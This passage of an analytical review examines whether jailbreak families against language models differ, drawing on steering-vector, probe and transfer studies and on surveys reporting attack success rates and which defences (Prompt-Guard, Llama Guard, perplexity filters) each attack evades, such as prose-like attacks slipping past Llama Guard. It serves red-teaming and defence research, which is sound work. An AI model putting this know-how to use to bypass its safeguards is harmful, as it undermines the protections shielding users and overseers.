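*Guarding the Guardrails* has data on combinations that people chose themselves. In a two-hour exercise, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 185. The researchers labelled each conversation with every technique they found in it.

The published table gives 2,347 family labels for 1,254 conversations, or 1.87 each, after excluding 110 conversations that used no technique. The 178 successful conversations among them have 323 labels, or 1.81 each, so on average they didn't draw on more families than the failed ones. This counts against the idea that combining families generally helps, but the students may have used more families on the harder tasks, which would hide a real benefit. The averages also don't count combinations of techniques within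 one family.

The figures for particular combinations look similar. The most effective pair combined prefix injection, which dictates how the answer should begin, with a mixture of legitimate and harmful objectives. It succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 (32%). Incremental poisoning, which introduces a harmful request gradually over several turns, succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%) when students used it alone. These samples are too small to distinguish the rates. The rates also come from different mixtures of tasks, so they can't replace a test of the same requests with and without each technique.

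Even a large interaction between two techniques in a well-controlled test would not establish a new mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal of harm exceeds 1. A request produces a signal of 1.5, and each of two techniques lowers it by 0.3. Either technique alone leaves the signal at 1.2, so the model refuses. Together they lower it to 0.9 and the model answers, although both techniques affect the same signal in the same way. To distinguish this case from one in which the combination works by a new mechanism, researchers would have to measure what the techniques do inside the model, separately and together.

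## Whether the families differ inside the model

Strictly speaking, two families of jailbreak have distinct mechanisms if their attacks change a model's internal activity in different ways to make it comply. Researchers can test this on open-weight models, whose internal activity they can record and alter. *NeuroBreak* (2025) uses "jailbreak mechanisms" in this sense, to mean the internal processes through which attacks bypass a model's safety mechanisms.

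Any two prompts produce somewhat different activity inside the model, so a difference alone doesn't show that two jailbreak families are distinct. A story and a piece of code would look different even if both asked for a cake recipe. The differences that matter are those that affect whether the model refuses.

### Activations, steering vectors and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, about 30 in many of the smaller models. After each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

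To find out how an attack changes the activations, researchers can run the same requests with and without it, record the activations *a* at the same layer and position, and average the differences over *n* requests:

*v* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ [*a*(request with attack) − *a*(request alone)]

The result *v* is a vector that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs. This is called steering, and *v* is then a steering vector. If subtracting *v* brings refusals back, and other changes of the same size don't, then *v* contains something that affects refusal.

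Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a value of 0.5 is far above chance.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it measures them along a single direction. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect more complicated patterns. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

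### One vector for each type of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models (Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), using 352 harmful requests. For each model, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked best and built a vector for each type from activations in a middle layer at the end of the user's instruction.

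The activation differences formed a separate cluster for each jailbreak type, even for GCG, which adds a different string of nonsense to each request. Yet the vectors all had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article were slightly less similar to the rest.

Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector. They subtracted each vector in turn while the model processed these jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage that still succeeded, compared with 100% before the subtraction.

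| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not built |
| AIM (a persona prompt) | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Least effective jailbreak vector | 13.1 | 13.9 | 0.4 | 10.7 |
| Random vector of equal length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Only 20 of the 240 to 280 examples for each model belong to the vector's own type, so these rates mostly describe its effect on other types. The GCG vector stopped every persona prompt, and the persona vectors stopped nearly every GCG prompt. The random vector, used as a control, stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks, so part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. Some of the random vector's apparent successes were garbled answers rather than refusals.

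Ball and colleagues also used the vectors in the other direction, adding them to plain harmful requests. Between 27% and 93% of these requests succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% with a random vector.

These results are good evidence that the vectors have something in common that affects refusal. They are weaker evidence that the attacks work in the same way, because subtracting a jailbreak vector could restore refusal at a late stage, however the attack had weakened it. One control would be to subtract the vectors from harmless requests. If the model began refusing those too, the vectors would mainly carry a general push towards or away from refusal.

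Ball and colleagues looked for the shared component in a harmfulness signal, obtained by contrasting harmful and harmless questions. Effective jailbreaks lowered this signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models, though much less in MPT 7B. But the prompts that lowered the signal most weren't the most successful, and a persona prompt called "evil confidant" succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small drop. Ball and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may also work in ways other than making a request register as less harmful.

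### Probes tested on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five models. The methods included prefix injection, misspelled text and prompts with many examples of harmful answers. Their probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

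The probes worked well on attack methods in their training data. For a harder test, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the remaining one. The table gives the range of mean accuracy across three kinds of probe: a linear one, a small neural network and a small transformer (the type of network that language models use).

| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on a held-out method | Success rate of the best attack |
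|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% | Over 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% | Over 60% |

Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt's representation rather than a universal direction. Ministral is an exception, and they link this to its lack of explicit safety training.

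The figures are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. The main probes were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, but most of the held-out sets contain 300 attempts, apparently every attempt with that method. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time. A probe trained on evenly split data could score poorly there by predicting too many successes, even if it ranked the prompts correctly. A measure of ranking would help show whether the probes ranked prompts badly or predicted too many successes.

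A probe can also do well on known methods by identifying which method was used. On Ministral, the AIM persona succeeded over 90% of the time and the median method 26%, so a probe that detects AIM can predict success and usually be right. This doesn't help with a method the probe wasn't trained on. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from the probes' reliance on method-specific features rather than from a lack of shared ones. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist that their probes failed to capture.

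They also used the probes to steer the models. For the linear probe, they moved the activations along its single direction. For the non-linear probes, they repeatedly adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction changed, and they limited the strength so that the models still did about as well on a general knowledge test. Without steering, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Steering with the small neural network raised that rate to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, while the linear probe only raised it to 27.8% or lowered it to 15.2%.

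This is causal evidence that a single direction misses something that matters for compliance, but it doesn't show that attack families differ, because the requests contained no attacks. If anything, it suggests a common component, since probes trained on a mixture of attacks found features that also control the response to plain requests. The study's case for distinct mechanisms depends on the held-out methods, where the non-linear probes did no better on average than the linear ones.

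Ball and colleagues compare prompts that contain an attack with prompts that don't, whereas Kirch and colleagues compare attacks that succeed with attacks that fail. Two methods could shift the activations in a similar way overall and still fail for different reasons.

### Transfer between models

Attacks developed on one model often work on another, which might suggest that they all exploit the same thing. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this transfer among 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model.

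The measure of similarity between two models uses 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, a prompt's neighbours are the 100 others whose activations are closest to its own. Two models are similar if they largely agree on which prompts are neighbours. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers, using only harmless requests. In one case this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated.

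Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent their input, as well as gaps in safety training. But the study measures similarity between models, so it doesn't show whether different attacks work the same way. A persona prompt and a cipher could both transfer between two similar models and still defeat refusal through different mechanisms within each model.

One could learn more about the families from the same data by calculating transfer separately for each strategy. Suppose persona prompts transferred well between two models but ciphers didn't, and the opposite held for another pair. The two strategies would then probably depend on different features of the models. If every strategy transferred between the same pairs, a common weakness would be more plausible.

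### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Ball and colleagues treated the model's harmfulness signal as the likely cause of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two do not always occur together. Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, so a few special tokens follow the last word of the request. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the last word depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the template depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse.

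They tested the distinction by giving the model a harmless request and asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, since the model has to answer "Certainly" if it judges the request harmful. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is consistent with the model now treating the request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to produce refusing words without changing the model's assessment of the request.

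A jailbreak can lower either the refusal signal or the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues found that GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewriting could make the model represent the request as harmless. If these patterns hold, GCG should be grouped with templates rather than with persuasion. But the three surveys compared earlier, by Chu, Xu and Yi and their colleagues, all separate GCG from GPTFuzzer, which modifies templates.

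Zhao and colleagues also reinterpret earlier results, including those of Ball and colleagues. Those studies measured activations at the end of the prompt, where the refusal signal is strongest. Successful jailbreaks may look alike there only because the model is about to accept all of them.

The 2026 studies below compare attacks inside newer models, but none repeats Ball and colleagues' steering test across attack types. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for one attack from each of three families. DAN uses a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task. The table shows the pattern for successful jailbreaks in a late layer of Llama, before the model begins to answer.

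| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

Each of the three attacks has a different profile, and Qwen showed a similar pattern. The results for DAN and PAIR also fit those of Zhao and colleagues for templates and persuasion, which is encouraging because the two groups used different attacks and mostly different models. DAN looks like a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and CodeAttack looks like mismatched generalization, though the measurements don't establish that those labels apply. PAIR doesn't fit neatly into either category.

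Once the model was writing its answer, both signals were high again for DAN and PAIR but still weaker for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues think the rise for DAN and PAIR comes too late to redirect an answer the model has already begun.

This study includes only one attack from each family, so the differences could be between the families or just between DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack. Showing that persona attacks are a distinct kind would require evidence that several persona prompts have profiles like DAN's and that few attacks from other families do.

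*TERM* (2026) compares more attacks and finds less order among them. In Llama 3.1 8B, some groups of attacks formed fairly distinct clusters, while others overlapped or lay close to harmless prompts. No single region contained all the attacks. The mapping method preserves which points are neighbours but not the directions between them, so separate clusters don't rule out a shared shift. Ball and colleagues found both clusters and similar vectors in the same data.

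The *TERM* measurements also left out the chat template unless a prompt already contained one. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the template's final tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%. Without those tokens, a signal of lost refusal shared by all the attacks might be harder to detect.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) provides evidence for a common direction in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. The paper derives a jailbreak direction from each of three datasets and uses it to counteract attacks. Replacing the original direction, which came from the HADES dataset, with one from either of the other two changed the attacks' success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. A direction derived from one category of harm, such as privacy violations, also counteracted attacks in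 other categories. This shows that the direction doesn't depend much on the subject of the request, but the paper compares datasets and categories of harm, not families of attack.

### A shared ending reached by different routes

The results of Ball and colleagues and those of Kirch and colleagues are compatible if attacks share a late step, the loss of refusal, but reach it by different routes. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the vector for attack type *i* is

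*v*ᵢ = *s* + *u*ᵢ,

where *s* is the same for all attacks and *u*ᵢ is specific to one type. Suppose also that the specific parts have the same length and are at right angles to *s* and to each other. The cosine similarity of any two vectors is then

|*s*|² ÷ (|*s*|² + |*u*|²),

which is 0.5 if the shared and specific parts are equally long. That is in the middle of the range Ball and colleagues found.

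Subtracting the vector for type 1 from a prompt that uses type 2 leaves a change of (*s* + *u*₂) − (*s* + *u*₁) = *u*₂ − *u*₁, which no longer contains the shared part *s*. If refusal depends on *s*, the model refuses again, even though the specific parts are completely different. But a probe that relies on the specific parts of nine attacks will do badly on a tenth. The data don't show that the vectors have this structure. The calculation shows only that moderate similarity and successful steering don't require a single mechanism.

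Researchers may also disagree partly because they measure at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and are almost at right angles in the late layers. Ball and colleagues took their vectors from the middle layers of their models. If the two directions nearly coincide there too, attacks that lower harmfulness and attacks that lower refusal would have looked much the same.

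PAIR complicates this interpretation. Chua and colleagues state that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but in their measurements PAIR leaves it active. If all attacks share a step in which refusal is lost, measuring this direction during prompt processing doesn't always detect it. The step might come later, when the model generates its first words, or the direction might capture only part of what makes the model refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work that found several independent refusal directions, which would fit the second explanation. An attack might then need to suppress only some of them, and the loss of refusal could be more than one step.

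The claim that different jailbreaks share an internal step also risks being true by definition. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so some internal difference between refusing and complying must exist. The claim is informative only if that difference is the same across attacks and appears before the answer does. Ball and colleagues' steering results support the claim better than the similarity between their attack vectors does, because steering with one attack's vector reliably stopped other attacks.

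On this interpretation, the number of kinds depends on where along the route one counts. Counting at the end might give one kind. Counting by which signals an attack lowers gives three in Chua and colleagues' data. With two signals that are each either high or low, the only other possible profile is both high, though finer measurements would allow more.

### What the experiments leave open

Most of these comparisons use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues included models of up to 70 billion, but they compared models rather than attacks. Outside researchers can't make the same measurements on commercial models whose activations are private. Larger models may read ciphers and code better, which could change the activations these attacks produce.

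The attacks are a narrow sample too. Ball and colleagues took most of their types from Wei and colleagues but left out multi-turn attacks and two encodings, Base64 and ROT13. They then kept only the types that worked well, which removed other forms of disguised text in most models. Many of the remaining types tell the model to adopt a persona or follow style rules, so they may resemble each other more than a broader selection would. Kirch and colleagues covered more methods, but the median method succeeded only 2% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

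All the studies also start with types already named, so they can show that two of those types differ but are less suited to finding a better grouping. If half of the persona prompts worked like GCG and half like PAIR, an average over all persona prompts would describe neither half.

A study could avoid this by analysing prompts one at a time and grouping them afterwards. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LOCA, a method that looks for the smallest internal change that makes the model refuse a particular jailbreak again. Researchers could apply it to many prompts from many attack methods, group the prompts by the changes they need, and calculate the adjusted Rand index between those groups and each survey's families.

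## Whether the families differ in success and in what stops them

A family of jailbreaks can also be useful for predicting how attacks behave, whatever happens inside the model. Researchers can test these predictions on commercial models too, since they only need the responses. For example, if the persona family is useful in this way, results for earlier persona attacks should indicate which models a new one will succeed on and which defences will stop it.

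A new attack's success rate on a few models can help predict how it will do on others, since a strong attack may be strong everywhere. Its name doesn't help, because there are no earlier results under that name. Knowing its family adds information only if the family's members share a pattern across models or defences that their average success rate doesn't show.

One way to check is to leave out one attack at a time and predict its success rate on each model twice, once from the average of the other attacks in its family and once from the average of all other attacks. If the family average is usually closer to the actual rate, knowing an attack's family helps predict its success. Families with only one attack are excluded because they have no other members to average. The check somewhat disadvantages small families, since an average of one or two attacks is less reliable than an average of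 twelve. We calculated the prediction errors below from published success rates.

### Seventeen methods on older models

Chu and colleagues ran their 17 methods on eight models, including Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested 16 of the methods against eight external defences. The conference version covers nine models. All the models named here are old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison between families is still useful.

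The table gives the range of average success rates within each family. For methods that need access to a model's internals, the averages cover only five open models.

| Family | Methods | Success without added defences | Success with all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 3 | 41–57% | 0% |
| Obfuscation-based | 4 | 12–62% | 1–34% |
| Heuristic-based | 3 | 55–85% | 0% |
| Feedback-based | 4 | 45–64% | 2–19% |
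| Fine-tuning-based | 2 | 34–52% | 0–4% |
| Parameter-based | 1 | 68% | Not reported |

On the five open models, predictions from the family are off by 14 percentage points on average, and predictions from all other attacks are off by 23. Some of this advantage comes from near-duplicates. Without TAP, Combination and one of the two "Devmode" prompts, the errors are 17 and 23 points, so predictions from the family are still more accurate.

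They also capture patterns that average success rates miss. The persona prompt AIM and the gradient-based COLD-Attack have similar averages across the five models, 41% and 45%. But AIM succeeds on 99% of questions with Vicuna and none with Llama 3, while COLD-Attack succeeds on 50% with Vicuna and 41% with Llama 3. The other two human-based prompts show the same pattern as AIM, succeeding on about 90% of questions with Vicuna and at most 2% with Llama 3.

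Without an attack, Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions. The persona prompts therefore made it refuse questions it would otherwise have answered, probably because their style triggered refusals.

MasterKey belongs to the fine-tuning-based family, but its success rates, 88% on Vicuna and 7% on Llama 3, follow almost the same pattern as AIM's. This is unsurprising, because Chu and colleagues represented MasterKey with a rewritten version of AIM. Here the text of the prompt predicts the result better than the family does.

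Results vary most within the obfuscation-based family. Base64, Combination and Zulu succeeded on 49% to 76% of questions with GPT-4 but did poorly on the open models. Chu and colleagues explain that only the more capable models could read the disguised requests. But with GPT-3.5, Zulu succeeded on 79% of questions and Base64 on 14%, so a model can be capable enough to read one disguise but not another. DrAttack, which splits a request into fragments, succeeded on at least 32% of questions with every model.

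### What the older defences stopped

The three heuristic-based methods were among the most successful, but Prompt-Guard, a lightweight classifier that screens prompts, reduced their success to about zero. This is the clearest result about defences, and Chu and colleagues attribute it to similar patterns that the prompts inherit from handwritten jailbreaks.

The same explanation applies to other families. Prompt-Guard also stopped the three human-based prompts, which are handwritten, and MasterKey, a fine-tuning-based method that starts from a handwritten prompt. It barely affected AdvPrompter, the other fine-tuning-based method, which needs no such prompt. AdvPrompter's success rate fell from 34% to 29%. So whether an attack starts from a handwritten jailbreak predicts the effect of this defence better than its family does.

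Zulu and Combination are both obfuscation-based attacks, meaning they disguise the text of a request, but two other defences each worked against only one of them. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut Zulu's success rate from 28% to 4% but left Combination's at 22%. Erase, which checks shortened versions of a prompt for harmful content, cut Combination's rate to 8% but left Zulu's at 28%.

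With all eight defences running, DrAttack still succeeded on 34% of questions, and COLD-Attack, PAIR and TAP on 17% to 19%. Chu and colleagues point out that none of these four needs a handwritten jailbreak to start from. GCG doesn't need one either, yet it fell to 2%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Without defences, COLD-Attack raised success on the five open models only about five points above the rate for plain questions, so many of its remaining successes may be questions that the models would have answered anyway.

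A model update can stop some attacks and leave others working, even when a filter stops them all. Chu and colleagues repeated the black-box attacks every two weeks and saw a sharp change in GPT-3.5 after an update in February 2024. The human-based prompts and most obfuscation-based attacks largely stopped working, while GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP remained fairly stable. Prompt-Guard had stopped both GPTFuzzer and the human-based prompts, so even the property that best predicted Prompt-Guard's results doesn't predict the effect of this update.

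### Thirteen attacks in the 2026 survey

*SoK*, the survey by Xu and colleagues, tests 13 attacks using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset. It runs them on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. These models are more recent than most of Chu's, though stronger ones have since replaced them. The newest include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. The table gives each attack's average success over the ten models.

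| Type | Attacks and average success |
|---|---|
| Logprob | LAA 58% |
| Multi-round | ActorBreaker 61% |
| Template | GPTFuzzer 52% |
| LLM | PAIR 50%, AutoDAN-Turbo 40% |
| Strategy | ReNeLLM 67%, CodeAttack 55%, PAP 49%, DrAttack 26% |
| Shuffle | FlipAttack 42%, Best-of-N 18% |
| Flaw | MultiJail 30%, CipherChat 27% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that strategy-based and multi-round attacks are generally the most effective, but there is little evidence for this. The table includes only one multi-round attack, ActorBreaker, and the success rates of the four strategy-based attacks run from 26% to 67%, which covers most of the range of all 13 attacks. A new strategy-based attack could plausibly rank almost anywhere among them.

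Predicting an attack's success on each model from other attacks of the same type gives an average error of 21 points, compared with 18 when predicting from all other attacks. Most types have only one or two members here, which puts them at a disadvantage, but they still offer no practical help in predicting where a new attack will succeed.

Success rates also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. MultiJail, which translates requests, and CipherChat, which encodes them, have almost the same average in the table, but MultiJail succeeded on 68.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and CipherChat on 9.5%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CipherChat did better, with 42.5% against MultiJail's 17%. LAA succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six models and at most 5% on the other four, so its average of 58% is far from its result on any of them.

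Chu and colleagues found DrAttack far stronger than the other obfuscation-based attacks, while Xu and colleagues found it the weakest strategy attack. On GPT-3.5, it scored 80% in the first study and 26.5% in the second. For the other three attacks that both studies ran on that model (LAA, GPTFuzzer and PAIR), the two scores differed by eight points or less. The studies used different questions, judges and model versions, but those differences affected all four attacks, so the DrAttack gap may come from how each group implemented it. A gap this large could easily hide a difference between families.

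### Whether the types predict the effect of defences

Xu and colleagues also tested five defences against all 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the relative reduction in success, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% reduction. The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the two kinds of prediction for this measure.

| Defence | How it works | Mistral: from type / from all | Llama: from type / from all |
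|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 25 / 29 | 11 / 8 |
| Llama Guard | Screens text with a safety classifier | 11 / 28 | 24 / 37 |
| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts by the model's activations | 17 / 18 | 11 / 12 |
| Aligner | Rewrites the model's answers | 17 / 18 | 40 / 25 |
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model | 27 / 16 | 24 / 17 |

Overall, the average error is about 21 points with or without the types. The types help only with Llama Guard, where they help considerably. Llama Guard cut the success of both shuffle attacks by at least 95% on both models. On Mistral it cut PAIR's success by only 25% and AutoDAN-Turbo's by only 31%, and on Llama it didn't reduce either.

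Grouping attacks by whether they mostly use ordinary prose might explain the Llama Guard results better. PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo, PAP and ActorBreaker all do, though they come from three types. On Mistral, Llama Guard removed between 21% and 33% of these four attacks' success, and at least 56% of every other attack's. On Llama, the ranges for the two groups overlap. Because this grouping is based on the same results it explains, it would need a test on new attacks before anyone relied on it.

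Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all the attacks, the main exceptions being ActorBreaker and MultiJail. It eliminated CipherChat's success on both models but cut MultiJail's by only 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama. This survey puts MultiJail and CipherChat in the same type, as would many schemes that sort by weakness. A developer who tested the defence only on CipherChat would greatly overestimate how well it handles translated requests.

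### A benchmark with few attacks per category

In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues analysed eleven attacks on eight newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

The attack categories differ considerably in how often they succeed. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct override and two categories that make small changes to the text fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, hardly above the rate for plain requests. Rates under attack varied less across the eleven hazard categories, from 14.78% to 22.66%.

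These differences could be due to the categories or just to the particular attacks tested. The taxonomy has eight categories, but Maple and colleagues excluded the only attack in one of them because the automatic evaluator couldn't assess it reliably. The other seven categories contain eleven attacks in total, so at least three have only one. Testing a strong role-play attack and a weak encoding attack would produce much the same figures even if the two families were equally effective on average.

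The spread in Xu and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of the problem. The standard deviation of average success within a type is about 14 points. If that also held for the MLCommons attacks, two attacks drawn at random from the same family would typically differ by

14 × √2 ≈ 20 points,

almost as much as the gap between role-play and encoding. The true figure may be smaller, because success rates in the MLCommons benchmark are lower. MLCommons has the data to calculate it but withholds the identity of the attacks and the results for each one, to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training against the test.

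Maple and colleagues suggest that low rates for encoding attacks may reflect models failing to decode the request rather than refusing it. The effect of encoding would then depend on the model, as in Chu's study. In the benchmark, the three smaller models became about 21 points less safe under attack, while the overall average implies that the five larger ones hardly changed. But the benchmark doesn't include results by category for each model, so readers can't tell which categories caused the difference.

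The evaluator's errors further complicate the comparison. On a set of human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, it would flag at least 37.9% of the responses in every category, even if all of them were safe. Every published category rate is lower, so the labelled responses must have been unusually hard to judge. The error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results, and some of the difference between categories may come from how well the evaluator handles each format.

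### Families in conversations written by people

*Guarding the Guardrails* has much more data on each family, though only for one small model, Minerva-7B. The paper's 1,364 conversations come from the exercise with master's students described earlier, and each can belong to several families.

| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
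| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks (outside the seven families) | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, appearing in 51% of conversations, but a family's popularity didn't predict its success well. The seven families' success rates differ by less than eight percentage points. A chi-squared test gives a 24% probability of differences at least this large if all seven were equally effective. The test is approximate because it treats overlapping conversations as independent.

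Success rates can differ more within a family than between families. When students combined prefix injection, a goal-conflict technique, with other techniques, they succeeded in 19 of about 61 conversations (31.1%), compared with about 10% of the family's other conversations. The mix of tasks may explain part of this gap, because one task, getting round arbitrary restrictions in the system prompt, had a success rate of 48%.

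The ranking also depends on how the researchers classified certain attacks. They separately counted 51 conversations that relied mainly on ready-made strings from automatic searches, although the taxonomy lists such strings under encoding and obfuscation. Adding these conversations to that family would raise its success rate from 9.4% to 13.2% and move it from last place to fourth, assuming none of them is already counted there.

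The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helps a language model detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it detected thirteen attacks it had previously missed but missed two it had previously detected, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

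But all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so any prompt that made GPT-5 flag more conversations would have raised its score, and the test could not measure false alarms. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 identified on average only 26% of the correct families, up from 22% without it. The division into families may therefore not be what helped it detect more attacks. Giving it the same techniques as a plain list, without the families, would help test this.

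### Separating a family effect from an attack effect

To compare variation between families with variation within them, one can calculate the share of the variation in average success that lies between families. This share needs a correction for chance, because a family with one member always accounts for that member perfectly. If *n* attacks are sorted into *k* families at random, the expected share is

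(*k* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1).

Differences between families account for 73% of the variation among Chu's 17 methods on the five open models, where chance would give 31%, and 56% among Xu's 13 attacks, where chance would give 50%. Variation between families therefore clearly exceeds variation within them in Chu's study, but there is no good evidence that it does in Xu's. The results for defences are weaker still, since in both studies attacks from the same family often needed different defences. An attack's family seems useful for a first guess about the attack, but not for assuming that a defence that stops one member will stop the rest.

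The two studies differ in attacks, models and family definitions, so they can't show whether Chu's families are better or whether those 17 methods happened to suit them. To settle this, a study would have to apply several taxonomies to the same results and include several attacks per family. Six per family would reduce the typical chance difference between two family averages from 20 points to about 8, if the standard deviation is again 14. The six shouldn't include close variants such as PAIR and TAP, which would make a family look more uniform than it is.

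With seven families, this means 42 attacks. Testing them on ten models, without a defence and with each of five defences, gives 42 × 10 × 6 = 2,520 combinations, or 252,000 responses at 100 requests each. Every attack should use the same requests and the same number of tries, and the models should also receive the requests unaltered. People who haven't seen the results should assign the attacks to families. At least some attacks should have two independent implementations, so that a difference between implementations, as with DrAttack, isn't mistaken for a difference between families.

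The analysis should separate how strong an attack is on average from where it succeeds. For attack *a* in family *f* on model *m*, the success rate can be written as

*y* = average + *F*(*f*) + *A*(*a*) + *M*(*m*) + *FM*(*f*, *m*) + *AM*(*a*, *m*) + error.

*F*, *A* and *M* are the general effects of the family, the attack and the model. *FM* is the pattern across models that members of a family share, and *AM* is the pattern specific to one attack. If *FM* varies more than *AM*, an attack's family predicts which models it will succeed on better than its average success rate does. Replacing models with defences tests whether the family also predicts what stops an attack.

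The researchers should then use each taxonomy to predict the results of attacks they left out of the analysis, and do the same with simpler properties, such as whether an attack starts from a handwritten jailbreak or reads as ordinary prose. If one of these properties predicted new results as accurately as a taxonomy with seven families, developers choosing defences would have little reason to use the taxonomy.

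## Placement rules and attempts at a common taxonomy

Before anyone can test whether jailbreak families predict anything, people have to agree on which attacks belong to which family. A taxonomy is reliable if two people who apply it separately put the same attack in the same family. It is valid if its families match real differences between attacks, such as what they do inside a model or which defences stop them.

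A reliable taxonomy needn't be valid. Two people sorting mushrooms by cap colour would agree nearly every time, but they would group poisonous and edible species together. An unreliable taxonomy is of little use even if the idea behind it is sound, because people can't tell which group a new attack belongs to. Placement rules for choosing between groups can make a taxonomy more reliable, but they make it more valid only if they are based on features that matter.

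### What MLCommons wanted from a taxonomy

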